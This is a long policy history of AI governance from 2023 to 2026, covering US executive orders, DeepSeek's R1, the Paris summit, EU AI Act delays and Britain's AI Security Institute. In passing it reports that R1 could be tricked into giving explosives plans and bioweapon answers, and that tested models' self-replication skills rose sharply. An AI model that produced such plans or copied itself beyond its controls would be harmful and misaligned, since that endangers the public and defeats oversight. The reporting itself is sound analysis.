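Trump told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a single platform where AI would help researchers form and test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

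Trump did not make AGI the goal or give AI supplies a DX rating, and an executive order cannot provide new money. The companies would keep developing their most capable models separately, for their own customers. A closer precedent is a plan for AI in science and security that the Energy Department published under Biden in July 2024, four months before the commission's report. The commission may have helped make the Manhattan Project a respectable comparison, but there is little sign that it shaped the programme.

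In July 2026 the commission's members visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where they discussed AI, among other topics, with Chinese officials, think tanks and businesses, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026). Kuiken, by then vice chair, said they wanted to return at least once a year. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published that November, covers topics including China's use of data and the AI "tech stack", the layers of chips, software and models that AI products depend on.

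Congress had meanwhile found a different reason to fear Chinese AI. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners concluded that China was deliberately spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to make other countries dependent on them. China could succeed at this without building AGI. American businesses were adopting the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The chairmen compared them to the Huawei equipment that small American phone companies had bought for similar reasons and that Congress later paid billions to remove.

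## DeepSeek, a new US administration and the Paris summit, January–February 2025

The China commission had asked for a race to AGI while Joe Biden was still president. In just over three weeks from 20 January 2025, Donald Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety, a Chinese company released a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best, and the United States refused to sign the statement of an AI summit in Paris. The dates mostly rule out the Chinese model as the cause of the other events.

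### Trump's first week

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items in the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He justified the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and gave no reason specific to AI. The revocation removed the legal basis for requiring developers to report large training runs and safety tests to the government.

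When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he was keeping a promise in the Republican platform of July 2024, which claimed that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The repeal did not depend on any event in January 2025 other than his inauguration.

DeepSeek released R1 the same day and let anyone download the model. The company had grown out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and few American politicians had heard of it.

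On 21 January Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. They announced Stargate, a company that planned to spend $500 billion from private investors on data centres for OpenAI over four years, beginning with $100 billion. The $500 billion total was about 15 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Trump offered to help the companies get electricity, and said he wanted to keep the industry in the United States because China was a competitor. Elon Musk, who was then working for Trump and suing OpenAI, wrote that the backers did not have the money.

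Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that day that read "America Must Win the AI War". Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, also wrote to Trump asking for more federal investment in computing and data. Scale sold training data to AI companies and had contracts with the Pentagon, so it stood to profit from the effort it was calling for.

Trump signed a replacement order, number 14179, on 23 January (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, the economy and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for this. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that hindered the new policy. The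 White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

Trump named neither China nor any catastrophic risk in the order. The only danger he described was AI with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not abolish the AI Safety Institute or ban any kind of safety test, and Biden's order had also called for American leadership. But Trump ranked dominance above safety. Officials now had to judge each existing safety measure by whether it obstructed dominance, and were not told to check whether pursuing dominance was safe.

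### What DeepSeek had done

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, the previous September, without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The company started with V3, a general model released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of a word, so running it takes much less computation than its size suggests. DeepSeek then gave the model questions in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer could mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek used simple rules to award points for a correct result and the right format.

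The training scores each answer by subtracting the group's average points from the answer's own and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn one point each, and points for format are left out, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The system adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with new questions.

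DeepSeek gave the model no examples of how to reason during this stage, but its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version's answers mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added readable examples and further training to produce R1.

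Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged R1 about as good as OpenAI's o1 in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek had reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margins and estimated that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American laboratories in efficiency. The Chinese company had therefore reproduced an American advance within months and released the model's weights for free, but it had not taken the lead.

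### The misread cost and the crash of 27 January

The $5.576 million figure that made DeepSeek famous was the cost it had given for training V3 a month before R1, though many people took it as the cost of creating R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips, which was probably around ten times as much. Because it covers only the training of one model, it is not comparable with the total budget of an American laboratory.

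Some sceptics wrongly accused DeepSeek of hiding its real costs. Epoch AI checked the reported cost against the model's design. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's chips could do that in the reported 55 days while running at only 23% of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI therefore thought the cost was surprisingly high.

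DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost of turning V3 into R1, which Epoch AI guessed was about $1 million. In September 2025 the company put it at $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Some coverage then repeated January's error with the new figure, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, which began by comparing the cost of that last step with the figures for American rivals.

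A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. That day, 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then. Investors feared that if developers could do so much with so few chips, they would buy fewer of them. Others replied that cheaper AI would increase demand for AI and therefore for chips, and Nvidia's sales kept growing.

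Little of the technical information was new that Monday. The V3 report had been public for a month and the R1 paper for a week. But more people were now paying attention, as is typical of a focusing event. The day before the crash, Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On Monday, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he added that cheaper methods could be a good thing. In early February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices.

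The crash clearly made more people in both parties talk about competition with China. But it cannot explain the revocation, Stargate, Scale AI's advertisement or the order on AI dominance, which all came before it.

### Opposite lessons from the same model

DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fit the American export rules of October 2022. According to Epoch AI, the links between H800s were less than half as fast as those between the unrestricted chips, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around this. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rules were too loose but weak evidence about the stricter 2023 rules.

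Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to make better use of scarce chips. It added that overly broad controls cost American companies sales without doing much for American leadership.

Dario Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. In an essay of 29 January, excerpted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, he wrote that R1 made the export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He argued that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling steadily for years and that DeepSeek's savings were roughly on trend. Companies spend such savings on more capable models, so they keep buying chips. He expected that AI better than nearly everyone at nearly everything would require millions of chips and might arrive as early as 2026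 or 2027, and he wanted to stop China from getting that many. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes his view that the field was at a temporary "crossover point", where several companies could make good reasoning models because nobody had yet spent much on this kind of training.

The disagreement is partly about what the controls are for. If one country has ten times as many chips as another and both learn a method that doubles what each chip can do, the first country still has ten times the computing power. DeepSeek had published its method, so this supports Amodei if the aim is to stay ahead at the frontier. But if the aim is to keep China from having AI good enough for surveillance, cyberattacks or export to other countries, efficiency gains defeat it, because the chips China already has will eventually be enough. Brookings' point about incentives is plausible but hard to test. American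 companies were also cutting costs without a chip shortage, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips and had never been money. Amodei was recommending a policy that would hold back a competitor of his own company.

The extent of DeepSeek's reliance on American models was also in dispute. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said on 28 January that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they deny deliberately adding such material in the final phase of V3's pre-training. If DeepSeek did rely heavily on American models, R1 is better evidence that China could follow closely than that it could lead, and chip controls alone would not preserve an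 American advantage.

People also found support in R1 for whatever they already thought about regulation. Sacks wrote on the day of the crash that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, which had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. That claim is doubtful, because the order required little of developers and OpenAI had released o1 while it was in force. Sacks was using DeepSeek to justify a decision that Trump had already made for other reasons.

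People worried about catastrophe were mainly concerned that anyone could now download and alter a strong reasoning model. In the revised paper, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing plans for explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that further training could remove its safeguards. They rated its built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek was not among the companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul. Rules in one country therefore cannot contain the risk, which is a reason to seek an agreement with China, or to give up on such rules if no agreement is possible.

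### How France changed the summit

The Paris AI Action Summit took place on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-host. It was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, but the French government had dropped "safety" from the name in 2024. The government had also organised the programme around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under "trust". The government made these decisions before the American election and the release of R1.

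Emmanuel Macron mainly wanted investment. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), he promoted an optimistic vision of AI to more than 1,000 participants. On the eve of the summit he announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France. According to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), he also advertised the country's nuclear power by changing Trump's oil slogan to "plug, baby, plug". The organisers hoped to make Europe a credible third contender beside the United States and China. The French government had thus moved from safety towards competitiveness without a change of president, although Macron's idea of competitiveness still included public-interest projects and limits on environmental impact.

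A draft of the summit's statement, dated 30 January, leaked a few days beforehand. Transformer's *Leaked* printed it in full. The drafters listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- international cooperation.

They proposed a platform for public-interest AI, and observatories to study AI's effects on energy and work. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not add to those commitments.

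One of the draft's omissions broke an agreement made in Seoul, where governments had said they would work out thresholds at which the risks from a model would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready to discuss before the summit in France. The draft had no thresholds and no plan for setting any. Transformer links this to the views of Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, who had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them. Yoshua Bengio's scientific report on AI risks, which governments had welcomed at Bletchley, had come out on 29 January, in time for the summit.

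### Who signed, and why the United States and Britain did not

Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained little but platitudes. He thought the United States would have no interest in signing it and that Britain should consider refusing too. The final statement was close to the draft, and both the United States, which had the leading AI companies, and Britain, which had hosted the first summit in the series, refused to sign it. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including India, Japan, Canada, the European Union and China, which had not signed the governments' declaration in Seoul.

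During the negotiations, American officials reportedly wanted the text to leave out AI's environmental impact, existential risk and the United Nations. The final text still mentioned sustainability and several UN initiatives. It did not mention existential risk, but neither did the January draft, and the French organisers had shown no wish to include it. American pressure may have kept it out, but the organisers might have omitted it anyway.

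Vance declined to sign the statement, as Deseret News (2025) noted, citing Reuters, and did not mention it in his speech. The Americans most likely objected to its language about inclusion and sustainability, which was close to what Trump had attacked on his first day in office. Britain also refused to sign. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. By that account, Britain refused partly because the statement was too weak on danger. But Starmer's government was also seeking growth from AI and good relations with Trump, and it could have found reasons to sign if it had wanted to.

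### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February. He set out four aims, according to the Roll Call transcript. He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the partner of choice for other countries. Governments, he argued, should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry as it was taking off. AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship". The administration would also ensure that AI created jobs for American workers.

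Vance spent most of his speech on regulation, mainly Europe's. He complained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the cost of complying with the EU's privacy law had led some small firms to block European users altogether. He said his government "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies. Neither law is mainly about AI or has much to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

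Vance then said that companies that already dominated the market were usually the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation, and that leaders should ask whether a safety rule served the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made a similar argument, but he had divided supporters of regulation into sincere believers ("Baptists") and those who stood to profit ("bootleggers"). Vance left out the sincere believers. He also promised a level playing field for big tech and "little tech", the term that Andreessen Horowitz had used for its political programme seven months earlier.

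The investors' campaign could explain this echo, but Vance may have shared their view from the start. He had been a venture capitalist himself, and as a senator in July 2024 he had already warned that large companies talked up the dangers of AI to obtain rules that favoured them. If he already agreed with the investors, they influenced policy more by helping people like him into office than by changing their minds. Vance's warning fits some of the evidence, since OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for regulation in 2023. It fits badly with the fight over California's SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed.

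On censorship, Vance recalled an AI image generator that had shown George Washington as black, and treated it as part of a wider effort by governments, businesses and nonprofits to advance a social agenda through AI. The example was real. Google's Gemini model had produced such pictures in 2024, embarrassing the company. Vance discussed the incident alongside safety regulation, which encouraged listeners to see the two as one project, as Andreessen had done in 2023. He accepted one kind of online protection, against adults who prey on children.

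Vance spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block them from getting more. He did not name China or call AI a race, but his audience would have known which country he meant. He warned governments that had bought cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment that working with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He added that if a deal seems too good to be true, the customer is probably the product. This sounds like a reference to DeepSeek, whose app had topped the charts two weeks earlier. The warning applies to the app, which sends users' data to China, but much less to the downloadable model, which a company can run on its own computers.

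JD Vance told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He conceded only near the end of his speech that safety concerns would not all disappear, adding that "focus matters" and that the focus now had to be on opportunity. He did not say which concerns would remain or who would deal with them. Whenever he mentioned risk, he meant excessive risk aversion, the risk of fines, or the risks innovators needed to take.

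A story he told just before that concession explains his position better. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". On this view, the danger of AI depends entirely on who holds it, so the remedy is to make sure the right people get it first. But the warnings at Bletchley had been partly about AI systems that might act against the people who control them, which a sword cannot do.

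Vance did not mention that possibility, AI-assisted biological weapons, or Bengio's report. He did not say whether the United States would keep testing models with its allies, and the American delegation reportedly included no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute. He promised that AI would never replace human beings, although Altman and Amodei expected systems as capable as people within a few years. A government that believed this forecast would have needed a policy for such systems, if only to keep them from the regimes Vance had warned about.

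### Reactions

Supporters saw the speech as a change in the direction of global AI policy. The free-market R Street Institute published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* the same day, praising Vance's "full-throated rejection" of Europe's precautionary approach. It also welcomed his preference for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without asking a regulator first.

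Critics disagreed about whom to blame. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, had already told Transformer that the statement was a "wasted opportunity". Some others who feared a catastrophe were glad that the United States and Britain had refused to sign, because they thought a document that ignored the gravest risks was worse than none. But they accused Vance of repeating the investors' talking points. Bengio said the science showed major risks that leaders needed to take far more seriously, and that the summit had missed the chance to do so.

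Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity. He said the next one should focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, a goal Vance would have shared, as well as on AI's risks and its disruption of the economy.

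## Europe and Britain turn to competitiveness, 2023–2025

In November 2023, weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for the most capable AI models out of European law. Much of the European Union's turn to competitiveness came before Donald Trump's return, whereas Britain was still promising a law on powerful models when he won the election in November 2024.

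The three governments were negotiating over the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme well, because people can use the same model for homework or for a cyberattack. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted for duties on the companies that develop such models.

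In their joint paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy accepted rules on how AI is used but wrote that its risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models, the large models on which others build applications, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" under a code of conduct. Each developer would publish a model card describing what its model could do, its limits and the results of security tests. Developers would face no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if developers kept breaking the code. They also rejected a "two-tier approach", meaning extra duties for the more powerful models. They wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

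France had reversed its position. Eighteen months earlier it had proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that negotiators had been making progress on a tiered system until the three governments objected under pressure from domestic AI companies.

### Mistral's lobbying

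The most important of those companies was Mistral, a Paris startup founded in April 2023. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. In 2023 he warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". He also helped launch an open letter in which 150 companies claimed the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

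Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that O's shares in Mistral had reportedly earned him €23 million. Money is an obvious explanation for his change of mind, but France's interests had also changed. In 2022 strict rules on large models would have applied mostly to American companies, but a year later they would also have applied to France's Mistral.

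Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives dined with President Macron and the founder of another startup, who wrote that Macron had announced something the founder had suggested only a week before. In Germany, the startup Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers asked the government to regulate applications but not the models themselves, and the three governments then drew the same distinction.

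This is fairly good evidence that lobbying shaped the paper, even though it comes from a hostile source. It does not show that the companies invented the argument. Ritchie and colleagues recount that British officials had written in July 2022, before ChatGPT or Mistral existed, that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. In December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, negotiators dropped most of the duties the Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models and kept mainly transparency rules. But they kept a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047, though Corporate Europe Observatory thought only GPT-4 met the EU threshold at the time.

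Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final law "perfectly manageable". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million in it. The deal was awkward for a company that had campaigned for European sovereignty. Despite the lighter rules, by January 2025 Mistral was the only European startup that could still plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025).

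### The Draghi report and the fear of falling behind

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on why Europe's economy was lagging. He blamed much of the gap with the United States on technology. Without the American high-tech sector, he said, EU productivity would have looked slightly better than America's (ANSA, 2024).

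Kroet (2024) reported in *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* that Draghi thought Europe had already lost the cloud computing market, where three American companies held more than 65%, but still had a chance in AI. Europe was behind there too, with about 70% of foundation models since 2017 coming from the United States and 15% from China. American companies received 61% of the world's funding for leading AI startups and Chinese companies 17%. Only 11% of EU companies used AI. heise online's *Draghi competition report* quotes his warning that Europe could become "completely dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad".

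Draghi's worry differed from the one behind the American essays of 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that a hostile power would reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else permanently. Draghi was worried that Europe lagged in companies, models and investment, and the country furthest ahead was its main ally, the United States. Keeping chips from China would not narrow that gap. Europe also would not have to come first in anything, since a carmaker can profit from AI whether or not its country built the most capable model. Both worries can lead to lighter regulation, but people who share Draghi's object mainly to the cost of compliance, while people who fear losing a race to AGI object mainly to the delay.

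The worry is also an old one. The AI Now Institute, which criticizes Draghi's argument, points out that in 1993 Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, was already blaming Europe's economic troubles on too little investment in high technology. European leaders could therefore fear falling behind in AI without having formed any new belief about it.

In October 2024 the EU's national leaders called for urgent action on Draghi's report and on another by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. Meeting in Budapest on 8 November, three days after the American election, they called for a "simplification revolution" in business regulation. The Commission followed with ten packages of changes from February 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The packages covered farming, chemicals, defence and food safety as well as AI. Because the AI Act was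 revised as part of this general effort to simplify regulation, its revision is weak evidence that leaders had changed their minds about the dangers of AI.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The plan was to raise €200 billion from public and private sources, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. She said the AI race was far from over. The Commission followed in April with the AI Continent Action Plan, which also covered data, skills and the use of AI in industry.

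In the same week as the summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, saying that no agreement was in sight. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. Kraus reports that France had begun to question the directive well before Trump's election, so it already faced opposition in Europe, even if the timing of the withdrawal suggests a concession to JD Vance, who attacked European regulation in Paris that week.

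Politicians and executives then pushed to delay the AI Act itself. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in its rollout. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mensch, who had found the law manageable a year earlier, asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused. In September Draghi also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. He noted that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three (Particle News, 2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay after all.

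There was a practical case for delaying the high-risk rules. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards is presumed to comply with the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Many member states were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules. A strong supporter of the rules could have accepted a delay on those grounds. Still, when ministers approved the delay in June 2026, the Cypriot minister chairing the talks presented it as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

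The delay is now law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the main high-risk rules would have taken effect.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
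| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Legislators also softened a duty to train staff in AI and stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery. But they added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time.

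The delayed rules mostly concern harms such as unfair hiring, wrongly refused credit and faulty safety equipment. The EU kept to its timetable for the rules on catastrophic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must address dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

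This pattern also helps in judging Trump's influence. According to Kraus, his administration lobbied against carrying out the AI Act. The Act's duties on the most powerful models fall mainly on American companies, so the EU would probably have delayed those duties if American pressure had been decisive. It instead delayed rules that weigh heavily on European manufacturers, banks and employers. American companies also gained, because they sell high-risk systems too, but Europe's worries about its own industry explain the choice better.

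### Britain's plan, bill and institute

Keir Starmer's Labour party won the British election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. On 6 November, the day after Trump's victory, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still expected to legislate within a year. The bill was to make the companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing legally binding.

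On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. It had commissioned the plan from the investor Matt Clifford in the summer of 2024, before the American election. Clifford had helped organise the Bletchley summit for the previous government. He made 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, zones where data centres would get faster planning permission, and a new unit to support British AI companies. Kyle wrote in his introduction that Britain should lead in "seizing the opportunities of AI, as we have done on AI safety". Clifford also recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute. At that point the government was adding growth to its safety policy and had not yet given up the bill.

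The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill after Trump's return because they wanted to align with his administration. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, but the government had introduced neither bill by the end of the year. The same prime minister and technology secretary had promised the bill and then delayed it, so a change of officeholders in Britain cannot explain the delay. Trump's return probably explains it at least in part, though the dispute over copyright also gave ministers a domestic reason to wait.

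Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus calls this a retreat from the institute's 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. These were the subjects in AI safety that Vance and other Republicans most disliked. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change.

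The institute's own publications largely support Kyle on catastrophic risk. In its founding document of November 2023, the institute planned to study models' usefulness for weapons and cyberattacks, their effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. Its research agenda of May 2025 still covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, and autonomous AI systems and ways to control them. Two months later, the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The main addition to its work was a team working with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

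The institute also continued to study loss of control, and to publish alarming results, after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. Ten months after the change, in a December 2025 report on trends in advanced AI, it wrote that models' success rate in its tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute did not claim that models were trying to escape.

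Postponing the bill mattered more than renaming the institute, because without the bill the institute had no legal power to require companies to submit models for testing or to block a release if the results were bad.

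## Competition becomes US policy, March–December 2025

While Britain was delaying its bill on powerful models, the Trump administration asked the public what to put in the AI action plan that the president had ordered in January. It received more than 10,000 comments, according to the White House (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic sent theirs a week apart in March, and both cited competition with China to support quite different requests.

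### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI referred to China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, as Transformer found. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and connected this to five requests:

- Protection from state laws. States had introduced 781 AI bills that year, which Lehane argued would burden American companies more than Chinese ones. Companies that volunteered for federal testing should be exempt from state rules on model security, such as California's SB 1047.
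- Freedom to train on copyrighted work. Chinese developers would do so anyway, and if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".
- Wider exports. More countries should be able to buy American chips freely, though not China.
- Help with data centres. Otherwise investors' money would go to projects backed by China. OpenAI wanted tax credits, faster permits and priority orders for turbines and transformers.
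- Faster government purchases of AI, because China had ambitious targets for using it in its own administration and army.

Most of these would have helped OpenAI even without a Chinese rival. The New York Times, for example, was already suing the company over its training data. Lehane had a point that a copyright rule binding only American developers would put them at a disadvantage. But that does not show how large the disadvantage would be, or why companies could not pay for the material.

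Anthropic (2025) also endorsed American "dominance" in AI. It expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted tighter chip controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. But it asked the administration to keep the US AI Safety Institute and give the government the staff and secure computers to test powerful models. It reported that its own latest model had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the intent was clearly malicious.

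Anthropic thought the government should require companies to run such tests if evidence showed critical risks to national security. OpenAI wanted testing to stay "purely voluntary", with legal protection as a reward. Anthropic's request for tighter chip controls also served its own interests, because the controls would have held back its Chinese competitors, but compulsory testing would have been a burden on it.

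### The Senate hearing and the renamed institute

On 8 May Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a hearing by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". According to the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz said that Congress had regulated the early internet lightly and American technology companies had flourished, while Europe had regulated heavily and fallen behind. He then asked how harmful it would be to require AI companies to get government approval in advance.

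Sam Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". thezvi recalls in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that two years earlier Altman had proposed an agency to issue and revoke licences for powerful AI systems. Altman held the same job both times, so new officeholders cannot directly explain this change, although he was now speaking to a different administration and a friendlier committee. He still thought self-regulation was not enough, but he told Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, that he had become more afraid that government regulation "could go too far".

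Schatz pointed out that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval. Cruz had cited SB 1047 as an example of the danger and said it was "overwhelmingly defeated", but California's legislature had passed the bill, and it did not require prior approval. China did have something close to prior approval. Since August 2023, it had required companies to complete a security assessment and register their chatbots with the government before offering them to the public. The checks mostly concerned political content, but DeepSeek had caught up while subject to them.

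Democrats at the hearing also wanted the United States to win the AI race. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned of "another Huawei", meaning a Chinese supplier that spreads worldwide before anyone objects. She argued that technical standards would help American companies move faster. Three of the four witnesses agreed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards. The fourth, Altman, thought they could help but were not necessary.

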